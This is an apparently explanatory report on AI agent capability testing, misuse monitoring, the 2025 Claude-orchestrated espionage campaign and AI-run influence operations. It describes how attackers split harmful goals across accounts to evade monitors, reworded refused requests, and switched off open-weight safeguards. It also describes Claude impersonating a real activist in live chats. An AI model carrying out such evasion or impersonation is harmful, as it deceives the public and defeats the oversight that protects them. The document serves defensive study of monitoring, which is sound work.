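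Those multiples are less certain than the existence of the gap. Naam extrapolated the horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, rather than using METR's measurements. The comparison also uses the 80% point, which METR's method estimates poorly. Part of the remaining gap comes from differences in what people measured. METR's human times come from newcomers, who take longer than a company's own researchers. Naam also discusses the objection that real requests may be vague or impossible.

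OpenAI's figures are more useful to a company that wants to delegate its own work, because that work will also depend on earlier conversations, unwritten rules and partly documented code. METR's figures are better for comparing models over time, because its tasks stay largely the same.

### Whether models use their full ability

An agent may also fail at a task it has the skills to complete. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities towards a given goal. They first tested each model's abilities on subtasks, then compared its performance on the whole task with what those abilities would allow. The tasks required models to gather information, think carefully and carry out a plan.

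Suppose a coding agent finds the right file in 90% of cases when asked only to find it, and fixes the fault in 90% of cases when given the file. If success at one step is independent of success at the other, the agent should complete 81% of repairs that require both. If it completes only 60%, it is achieving about three quarters of what its skills allow, perhaps because it stops searching after the first plausible file.

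Most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested did not fully use their abilities. How fully a model used its abilities was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from its performance, so a more capable model was not necessarily more goal-directed. Prompts that urged the models to try harder had only a moderate effect. The tests used models available in early 2025, and the results may differ for newer ones.

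A time horizon combines an agent's skill and how well it uses that skill into one number. Testing the agent on each subtask separately can help distinguish the two. If it passes the subtasks but fails the whole task, the developer can check the trace for lost information or early stopping before paying for a stronger model. However, combining the parts may require a skill that none of the subtasks tests, and the agent's lack of that skill would then look like a lack of effort.

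### Testing an agent on one's own tasks

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, even though two of the models lead its own capabilities index. Other organisations can run a similar test:

1. Collect tasks that staff have recently finished, including unclear and tedious ones, and record how long each took. Leave out anything the agent could look up, such as a fix that is already in the code it can read.
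2. Before the first run, write down what an acceptable result must contain. For work that needs judgment, have someone rate the results without knowing whether a person or an agent produced them.
3. Use the harness, tools and permissions that the agent will have in practice, since a different harness can change the result.
4. Run each task several times and note whether the agent succeeds always, sometimes or never.
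5. Read a sample of traces, including successful ones, to check that the agent did the work and stayed within its permissions.
6. Report the results by type of work as well as by length.

Testing an agent on more tasks improves the estimate of its success rate more than repeating the same tasks does. If an agent succeeds on 10 of 20 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 30% to 70%. Repeating those 20 tasks narrows the interval only a little, because an agent usually gets the same result each time it attempts a given task. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many tasks.

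The success rate an organisation needs depends on the cost of checking. If a task takes a person *T* hours, and instructing the agent and checking its result takes *c* hours, then with a success rate of *p* the person spends on average

*c* + (1 − *p*)*T*

hours, provided that they catch every failure and then do the task themselves. This saves time if *p* is greater than *c*/*T*. For a three-hour task that takes half an hour to instruct and check, a success rate of 17% is enough to break even, and OpenAI's 46% would reduce the average to just over two hours. If checking takes two hours, as it might for a research proposal, the agent has to succeed 67% of the time. The formula leaves out the damage from failures that nobody notices, which can outweigh any time saved when the agent works on a payment system or a live database.

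## Recognising a harmful goal behind harmless steps

An agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. Listing the programs on a server, testing whether a password works and sorting the contents of a database are routine tasks for a company's security staff, but intruders do them too. Security staff and intruders differ in their goals, which a user may never reveal to the model.

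Even a simple action can serve a harmful goal. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site, or running a click farm that cheats advertisers with fake clicks. The goal is even harder to recognise when several agents divide the work, because each sees only its own subtask.

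### How evidence builds up over many steps

Suppose one user in 10,000 has a certain harmful goal, and a particular kind of step is twice as likely from a user with that goal as from anyone else. Before seeing any steps, the odds that a given user has the goal are 1 to 9,999. By Bayes' rule, each such step doubles them:

odds after *n* steps = 2ⁿ / 9,999

The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

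| Steps observed | Probability of the harmful goal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 14 | 62% |
| 20 | 99% |

A reviewer can learn almost nothing about a user's goal from a single step. After 14 steps, the user is more likely than not to have a harmful goal, but 38% of users with the same record would still be innocent.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer knows how rare the goal is and how strongly each step points to it, but in practice both numbers are estimates. It also assumes that the steps are independent once the goal is known, but steps in real work often occur together. A person who scans one server for an authorised security test will probably scan the others. If 14 steps carry only as much information as seven independent ones, the probability of a harmful goal is 1.3% instead of 62%.

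A harmful goal is harder to recognise when other users take the same steps for legitimate work. Suppose the 10,000 users include ten security testers who take these steps as often as the attacker does. Fourteen steps then raise the probability that a user is the attacker to only 8.6%, and no number of further steps can raise it above one in eleven. The reviewer needs another kind of evidence, such as proof that the network's owner agreed to the test.

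Finally, the reviewer has to know that all the steps come from one actor. If the 14 steps come from seven accounts, two from each, the probability for each account is just 0.04%. The same problem arises when someone divides the work among several companies' models.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

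The group had built a harness that split each intrusion into technical tasks for separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important decisions, such as when to move from exploring a network to breaking in, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and the human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

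Logan Graham of Anthropic told Congress in December 2025 that the attackers had spread the work over many accounts, so the malicious pattern appeared only when investigators put the parts together (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). One of Anthropic's detection systems prompted a human investigation within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, and the company banned the accounts over the following ten days. Graham's preliminary estimate was that one operator using Claude could do the work of a ten-person team.

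Claude also made mistakes that limited its usefulness to the attackers. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Most of the intrusions failed, and Graham testified that the campaign used no fundamentally new techniques.

Outside experts questioned how much the model had contributed. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, acknowledged that people had built the harness and that this was the hardest part. The 80% to 90% figure covers tactical work, so it does not measure that effort. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, pointed out that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done just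 as well.

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no technical indicators that defenders could use to look for the same attackers. Klein replied that the company had shared them privately. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state group would use a closely watched American model, and suggested that the group may have wanted publicity. The Stack reported that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open models regulated out of existence.

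These objections mostly concern the model's share of the work and Anthropic's motives. They give little reason to doubt that the campaign took place, but outsiders still cannot check the percentages. Later evidence, which also comes from Anthropic and so is not independent, suggests that the campaign was not an isolated case. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the same method has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and that freely available software reproduces much of the harness.

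*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares the espionage group with other users. It uses MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, to analyse 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The espionage group received the highest possible risk score but used only 30 techniques. The median account used 16, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. A reviewer who only counted techniques would therefore not have picked out the group. It differed from the others in how its agents chained the steps together, and the catalogue has no entry for this.

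### Summarising the summaries

Many safety filters give each interaction a score for how harmful it looks. A click farm would receive thousands of low scores, and adding them up would not reveal what the clicks were for. Sumers and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, described an alternative in February 2025. The company used it to monitor agents that operate a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard:

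1. A model reduces each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, to a few hundred. The summary records what the user seems to want and any effects outside the conversation.
2. A model reads up to hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and describes the overall pattern. It cites the interactions that best support its description.
3. The model also assigns a level of harm, which determines whether a person should look at the case.
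4. The human reviewer reads the overall summary. If it suggests a violation, the reviewer checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others before the company takes action.

Staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. Sumers and colleagues do not report how many harmful users the whole system caught or how many innocent users it flagged. In one case, the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions did not list that kind of harm. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour it found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

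Grouping by user helps with the click farm only if the operator uses one account. Another Anthropic system, Clio, looks for patterns across many users, but in less detail.

A reviewer also has to decide which accounts to examine first. Guru and colleagues score each account on the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. They add the three parts because multiplying them would give zero whenever one was missing. An account with working malware but no known victim can therefore still receive attention. An inexperienced user who creates something dangerous by accident can too, so a high score is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove intent.

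### Flagging the right moment

A monitor can also read an agent's trace while the agent is working and stop the agent before the harm occurs. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested how well monitors choose when to do this in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. Part of their test consists of 582 simulated traces in which a user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen requests, along with 583 harmless traces.

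Each harmful trace has a marked window that runs from when the agent first commits to something harmful until it carries out the final goal. A flag before this window interrupts someone when the agent hasn't yet done anything wrong, and a flag after it comes once the damage is done. The table shows results for monitors that use the model Gemma 4 and flag at most 10% of harmless traces.

| What the monitor judges | Harmful traces flagged | First flag inside the window |
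|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% |
| The purpose of all messages so far | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, given all messages so far | 94% | 43% |
| Relevant quotations from the messages so far | 93% | 50% |

Monitors caught more harmful traces when they read the whole history, but the monitor that caught the most was also the worst at timing its flags. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

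The monitor that saw only one message at a time still did fairly well, probably because the agents in many traces did something plainly harmful before the end. A campaign whose steps all look innocent would be harder to detect. The timing results are somewhat optimistic, because Pramod and colleagues chose the best alarm threshold on the same traces they used for scoring. When they set the threshold on separate traces, the share of well-timed flags fell by about 12 percentage points on average. One model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tools, so real traffic may give different results.

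### Linking separate accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for campaigns that spread their steps over several accounts. An ordinary monitor first gives each new request a suspicion score. The system then converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. If a group collects enough moderately suspicious requests, a second model checks whether they belong to one campaign. About 99% of requests pass with almost no added delay.

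The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks among harmless conversations and compared this system with an ordinary monitor, which reads one conversation at a time. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Linking accounts | 81% to 87% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
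| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Linking accounts | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85% | 9.0% |
| 100 | Linking accounts | 85% | 4.3% |

At the higher traffic level, linking accounts roughly halved the false alarms needed to catch 85% of campaigns. It also caught campaigns earlier. However, Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, and that a determined attacker can still hide evidence from the system.

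The method also helped against people who repeatedly tried to get the model to break its rules, because they reused similar requests even after changing accounts. The system flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. A long history within one conversation did not have the same effect.

### Sharing findings between companies

A provider cannot link steps taken on a competitor's service unless the companies share information. After the espionage campaign, Anthropic gave technical indicators to other AI developers so that they could look for the same group.

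In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the six companies in the pilot as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies can share information about weaknesses in models, threats such as known attackers, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security.

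The Forum kept the agreement narrow so that companies would keep taking part and the information would be useful to the teams working on these risks. It warns that any such exchange quickly loses value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. The companies must also comply with competition law. An influence campaign that uses a model only to write ordinary-looking posts may fall outside all three categories.

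Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a one-year progress update, reports that members have exchanged collections of methods for bypassing safeguards and information about security vulnerabilities. It says this has helped them improve their safety measures, but doesn't give figures for how many harmful users or campaigns the exchange helped to find. The Forum plans to try sharing with other AI developers.

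### Privacy and false accusations

A monitor has to read everyone's conversations to find a few harmful users. Pramod and colleagues call monitors a form of surveillance. Summaries reduce how much text human reviewers read, but they can still contain private information, so Anthropic applies the same access rules to them as to the original conversations. Linking accounts intrudes further on privacy because the provider has to compare users with strangers, and a person may come under suspicion partly because of what those strangers asked.

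Even a small error rate affects many people when the harm is rare. If 100 out of a million conversations are harmful, a monitor that refuses 4.3% of the harmless ones would refuse about 43,000 of them. Even if it caught all 100 harmful conversations, more than 99% of its refusals would be mistakes. A provider should therefore treat a flag as a reason to look more closely, and require stronger evidence before banning anyone.

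Some monitors also flag users when the model has already prevented the harm. Pramod and colleagues created traces in which the agent refused to take the first harmful action. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these traces.

People who do legitimate security work are especially at risk of being falsely accused, because their steps resemble an attacker's. Anthropic has a verification programme that lets them continue work its filters might otherwise block. If the checks are reliable, they provide evidence that watching more steps cannot. Users must also reveal more about themselves and their work.

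### What providers cannot see

A provider's records cover only its own service. Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only the part of the espionage campaign that used Claude. If the group also used other models, the operators of those models would hold the rest of the evidence.

With open-weight models, the developer may have no records, because the person running the model holds the trace and can delete it. A group that expects a provider to watch its account can switch to an open-weight model, which may be less capable. Investigators then have to rely on evidence the agent leaves elsewhere, such as login records on a victim's server.

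## Influence operations run by AI agents

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a population believes or does by covert or deceptive means. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines such operations as deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or political outcomes without revealing who is behind them or what they intend. The deception may be only about who is speaking, so a true statement can be part of an operation. Anthropic gives the example of a hundred social media accounts that appear to belong to ordinary citizens and all promote the same political view for a week. Any one of the posts could be a sincere opinion.

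Marketing firms, newspapers and political parties openly do much of the same work, such as researching an audience and scheduling posts. It is therefore hard to infer the goal from a single step, as with the cyberattacks described earlier.

### The stages of a campaign

Organisers first set an aim, such as weakening support for a foreign government. They then study the audience, prepare identities and content, distribute the content, and measure the response so they can adjust the next round.

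| Stage | Earlier tools | What an agent can add |
|---|---|---|
| Setting an aim | None, since people decide | Drafting plans for people to approve |
| Studying an audience | Polls, statistics on clicks | Reading and sorting large numbers of posts in many languages |
| Preparing identities and content | Templates, translation software | Writing varied content and keeping a record for each identity |
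| Distributing | Scheduled posts, bots that follow a script | Choosing where to post and answering individual replies |
| Measuring and adjusting | Counts of likes and views, which people interpret | Changing the next post in response to the results |

Before language models, automation mainly helped with distribution. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes older networks of fake accounts as dependent on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts. Operators then began using language models to do some of the writing. In May 2024, Michigan Public reported that none of the operations OpenAI had disrupted used only AI-generated content. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said that AI increased the volume of content and improved translations but did not solve the main problem of getting the content in front of people in a credible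 way.

Models soon helped with research too. According to a Google report summarised by FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, Iranian users asked the model Gemini for details of political and economic issues in several regions, and Chinese users researched current events in the United States.

In all these cases, a person still had to move the work from one stage to the next. An agent with access to social media accounts can do this itself by posting a comment, reading the replies and choosing the next comment.

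Mistakes matter less in a campaign than in the long tasks described earlier, where one wrong step could ruin the result. If a tenth of the comments are clumsy, the rest still appear. But a mistake that reveals a link between the accounts can expose the whole network. Measuring success is harder to automate well. Software can count likes within seconds, but likes don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

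### The forecast of January 2023

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) predicted that language models would lower the cost of influence operations, which would attract more propagandists, including firms for hire, and make larger campaigns possible. It also predicted new tactics, such as chatbots that talk to people one at a time, and more persuasive text that would be harder to detect because it was less repetitive.

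The predictions about cost, scale and firms for hire have come true. So have those about live conversations, though reports of these are still rare. It is much less certain whether the campaigns persuade more people. Renée DiResta, who co-wrote the forecast, wrote in October 2026 that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question (DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*). The prediction about detection is hard to judge because nobody can count the campaigns that investigators missed.

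The forecast was mainly about models that generate text. Later work considers what might happen when agents also run the accounts.

### What counts as an AI swarm

Schroeder and colleagues, whose article appeared in the journal *Science* in 2026, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

1. keeps lasting identities and memory,
2. coordinates toward shared objectives while varying tone and content,
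3. adapts in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and people's responses,
4. operates with minimal human oversight, and
5. can work across several platforms.

A network of bots that repost the same message fails most of these conditions. A person who uses a chatbot to write posts for a hundred accounts may meet the second and fifth, but not the fourth.

The article describes five advances that make swarms possible, often with tentative words such as "could" and "may". The table separates what was documented in campaigns reported by October 2026 from what is still a projection.

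| Advance | Documented | Projected |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid coordination | Hundreds of agents have coordinated messages across fake accounts | One operator runs thousands of identities, and the agents divide the work and develop their own norms |
| Mapping and entering communities | Operators have used AI to sort voters and individuals into target groups | Agents find vulnerable communities and win followers there by themselves |
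| Imitating people | An AI-assisted account has held live conversations in a real person's name | Accounts behave so differently from one another that detectors miss the network |
| Self-improvement | Meta reports systems that adapt content, but without details | Agents run millions of small experiments and spread the most successful versions |
| Constant presence | Networks have stayed active for months | Agents gradually change a community's language and identity |

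The evidence is weakest for self-improvement, which is also the advance that would most clearly separate a swarm from a large automated publishing system.

### The influence service of 2025

Anthropic's first threat report, in March 2025, described a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 political personas for its clients. Besides writing posts, Claude made many small tactical decisions about when the accounts should comment on, like or share posts by real users. The clients' interests determined the political aims.

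Software Plaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas* reports that a structured record tracked each persona's activity and changing political position, which kept the persona consistent across platforms and languages. Anthropic found at least four separate campaigns. The service aimed for long-term engagement rather than posts that spread quickly. Anthropic's researchers considered this approach harder to detect and possibly more effective.

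### Nine cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine more influence operations. It rates most of them on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far content spread, from Category One (confined to one community on one platform) to Category Six.

| Operator | Target | Reported scale | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator for a Russian influence organisation | Central African Republic | Daily content for a radio station | Four |
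| French advertising agency | Six continents | About 70 fake news sites and 8,913 articles | Two |
| Turkish technology company | Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | Two |
| Four users supplying Russian state media | Moldova, Latin America, Africa and a global audience | Unknown share of the outlets' output | None given |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Iran and other countries | Plans and content for many platforms | Three |
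| One person in Bangladesh | Rural supporters of a political party | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Three |
| People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement | Iranians at home and abroad | More than 500 channels searched for personal profiles | Two |
| One person in Kenya | Kenyan public | Posts in batches of 50 | One |
| User linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | The Muslim Brotherhood, UN bodies and European politicians | About 300 fake accounts | Three |

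The Bangladeshi operation was among the most automated. Each batch contained 15 headlines and three detailed stories, so the reported total is about 100 batches. Other software turned the material into videos and queued them for publication. Anthropic calls the operation semi-autonomous. A person had chosen the party to support, the audience and the emotional topics, and Anthropic does not describe the software changing its approach in response to viewers. As this report uses the terms, the operation was closer to a fixed workflow than to an agent.

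The French agency's system also followed a fixed pattern. It rewrote real news for different audiences, sometimes giving the same story opposite political slants. It published in about 20 languages, but most articles attracted little visible engagement. Anthropic suspects that one or more paying customers had an interest in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but could not confirm who they were.

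In the Iranian opposition case, several people used a shared agent platform with long-term memory, which let the agent keep producing content without a person directing every session. In one part of the operation, Claude read about 8,400 of a real activist's posts, imitated the activist, and held live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. People still controlled the wider campaign through a committee that approved content and managers who reviewed it.

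Shared files can also replace some of the communication between agents or workers. In the Emirati case, one document contained the campaign's objective and guided hundreds of sessions. Across its cases, Anthropic found that people could use the same central instructions without coordinating or even knowing about one another. A provider that looks for messages between participants may therefore find none.

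Claude also did much of the office work. The coordinator in the Central African Republic used it to write employment contracts and score staff articles, and asked it which employees to keep. When the coordinator asked it to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them, Claude refused, and the coordinator turned to claims from anonymous sources instead. In Malaysia, operators reworded some of the requests Claude refused and continued. The refusals prevented some outputs but did not end the campaigns.

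Most of the content in these nine cases drew little or no genuine engagement, partly because Anthropic disrupted some operations before they had an audience. Reach was widest where state media already had listeners or viewers. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common each type of operation is.

### Agents at every stage

On 18 September 2026, the *New York Times* reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used agents built on Chinese open-weight models to run influence campaigns with little human involvement. US officials said this was one of the first times such agents had handled "every stage", from creating fake accounts to coordinating their messages (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*). Hundreds of agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and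 filled them with false posts about politics and current events. In most cases, the operators had switched off the safeguards that would normally make a model refuse.

Investigators traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to state-backed groups, and two Israeli campaigns to private companies. Officials and researchers called the campaigns crude but were more concerned about the method, because no company can shut down an open-weight model that runs on the operator's own computers.

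*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), as reprinted in ChinaTechNews, describes how the Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in large cities. They spread popular memes and criticism of the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians in comments. The accounts were active in the first half of 2026 and had nearly 80,000 followers. That is a sizeable following for a crude campaign, but it does not show how many people read the posts. The article gives much less detail about the scale of the Chinese campaign.

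IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv, ran one of the Israeli campaigns, according to the newspaper. A US security official said that its agents created thousands of accounts, responded to discussions of the coming Israeli election, and posted content both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

IntelEye denies running influence campaigns. In The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*, its co-founder Maor Sellek describes the work as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. Sellek says that the company bought 10,000 accounts and gave autonomous agents control of them, but that only about 1,000 worked and the agents' comments were not very successful. The official, by contrast, described the agents as creating the accounts. In both descriptions, agents operated a large network of accounts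 on real platforms, whatever the company's purpose was.

Meta said in an August report that AI had become part of automated systems that create, adapt and spread content "with minimal human intervention". It identified Iranian and Israeli campaigns that used AI but gave no details, so outsiders cannot tell how much the systems adapted or what they adapted to.

### Older methods with help from AI

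The two operations described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, were much less automated. OpenAI rated their severity 4 and 5 out of 6, and they were the first it had reported as high-impact (Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

The higher-rated operation was Russian. It ran a supposed research centre in Latin America and mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the centre's local employees did original research and apparently had no idea they were working for Russians. Lautman (2026) writes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the operators also impersonated government officials and tricked schools into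 holding events for use in propaganda.

The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign content (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026)), but they did use ChatGPT for some forged leaks and audio scripts. According to Antoniuk, some of the resulting falsehoods reached enough people that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them.

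The Iranian operation used seven invented journalists to offer articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to online publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished under those names in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One of the outlets had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and draft messages to editors, but the editors chose what to publish. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

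OpenAI concluded that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, similarly concluded that Iran's overall use of AI in 2026 very likely accelerated existing abilities rather than creating new ones.

Several other campaigns fit this description:

- OpenAI disrupted four China-linked operations between March and June 2025 that combined influence work with surveillance and social engineering, meaning the use of deception to obtain information or access (The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025)).
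- In February 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user had asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026)).
- A network from China opposed the building of data centres in the United States while hiding its origin, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026).
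- In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts that promoted a supposed institute of experts. The campaign did not rely on deepfakes or a large network of bots. It built an organisation that looked credible and used social media to direct people to it (Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*).

### Who made the decisions

The table compares the best-documented operations. "Software" means a program that follows a fixed procedure, and "agents" means systems that choose at least some of their own actions.

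| Operation | Aim and audience | Identities and content | Distribution | Measurement and adjustment | Who made the main decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence service, 2025 | Clients and operators | Claude | Claude chose when accounts reacted | Software tracked each persona | People set aims, Claude chose many actions |
| French agency | People | Claude, from fixed instructions | Websites and linked accounts | Not described | People |
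| Malaysian platform | People, using census and voter data | People and Claude | Software-managed accounts | Software displayed likes and views | People |
| Bangladeshi network | One person | Claude, in batches | Software, on a schedule | Not described | One person |
| Iranian opposition | People, using profiles made with AI | Shared agent and staff | Agent, staff and the movement's media | Committee and managers | People, with the agent choosing some replies |
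| Iran, *New York Times* report | State-backed operators | Agents | Agents | Not described | People set the aim, agents ran the accounts |
| IntelEye | Company | Agents, using accounts the company says it bought | Agents | Not described | Company set up the work, agents ran the accounts |
| Russian false front | People | Mostly people, with some forgeries by ChatGPT | Local staff, events and news outlets | People, with reports by ChatGPT | People |
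| Iranian false journalists | People | People and ChatGPT | Editors of real publications | People, with reports by ChatGPT | People |

People appear to have chosen the aim in every case. The operations differ most in distribution, where agents replaced people in the campaigns the *New York Times* described. Public reports contain the least detail about measurement and adjustment, the stage that matters most for deciding whether a campaign was adaptive.

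Greater automation did not bring greater reach. The Russian false front received the highest rating of all these operations, although it used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports. Anthropic's highest-rated case relied on an established radio station, but the French network's thousands of articles stayed largely within its own sites and accounts. This fits Nimmo's 2024 view that distribution was the main obstacle.

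The comparison has two weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI each rated their own cases, and neither published a rating for the campaigns run on open-weight models. Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a growing number of actors appear to use several models. The two companies' highest-rated cases may be related, because Anthropic linked the coordinator in the Central African Republic to the Russian organisation Politology, and OpenAI found evidence suggesting that the same organisation was connected to the Latin American campaign.

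### Whether the reports of autonomy conflict

In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues wrote in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there was "currently no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. This seems to contradict the *New York Times*, which had reported a few weeks earlier that agents handled every stage of several campaigns. Most of the disagreement comes from unclear terms.

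The officials used "every stage" to mean the work from creating accounts to coordinating messages. People decided what the campaign was for, chose the models, removed the safeguards and started the agents. An agent can thus carry out every stage of a campaign without being fully autonomous, much as a coding agent can complete every step of a repair that a user requested.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* distinguishes several levels of automation. In AI-assisted production, people use a model to write content. In a network of coordinated personas, a central operator manages many artificial identities. An adaptive multi-agent campaign also divides tasks among its agents and changes in response to feedback. The paper describes swarms that revise their own goals as still speculative.

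The Kenyan posts and most of the work in the Russian false front belong to the first level. The French and Malaysian networks fit the second. The campaigns reported in the *New York Times* reached at least the second level and may have reached the third, since agents coordinated their messages and Meta mentions systems that "adapt" content. To confirm the third level, investigators would need to show that results from earlier posts changed what the agents did next.

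Another part of the difference comes from how "scale" is understood. IntelEye says it had about 1,000 working accounts, and the Iranian accounts had nearly 80,000 followers. These numbers are large for an experiment but small beside the audience of a national broadcaster. The newspaper relied heavily on anonymous officials, and neither they nor Meta released data that would let other researchers check how independently the agents worked. IntelEye's partial confirmation is therefore valuable, even though the company disputes the purpose.

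The October paper says that the use of small open-weight models in coordinated campaigns outside the laboratory "remains untested". This is harder to reconcile with the news reports. The *New York Times* describes real campaigns run on open-weight models, and IntelEye confirms that it used DeepSeek. Both accounts can be correct only if these campaigns used larger models than the ones the paper discusses.

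Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect mixed operations to come before fully autonomous ones, with people supplying local knowledge, credibility and access, and AI supplying volume, translation and variety. OpenAI's October cases closely match that expectation. The campaigns run on open-weight models suggest that some operators had already begun handing more of the work to AI in the first half of 2026. The agents' traces could show whether the agents changed tactics without human instructions, but the operators hold them.

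## Judging the effect of influence campaigns and detecting them

A campaign's size is a poor measure of its effect. Investigators can usually count the items a campaign published and the accounts it ran, but they have more trouble finding out how many people saw the material, how many changed their minds, and how many then acted differently. A campaign can do well on any of these measures and still fail on the next.

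### Output and reach

AI has increased the output of influence campaigns. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report by the network-analysis company Graphika, found that campaigns now produce material faster and on a larger scale. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia. The site published more articles after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

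More material does not automatically bring more readers. One Russia-linked operation used ChatGPT to help it invent a research institute and list real experts without their consent. Its posts reached few people, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

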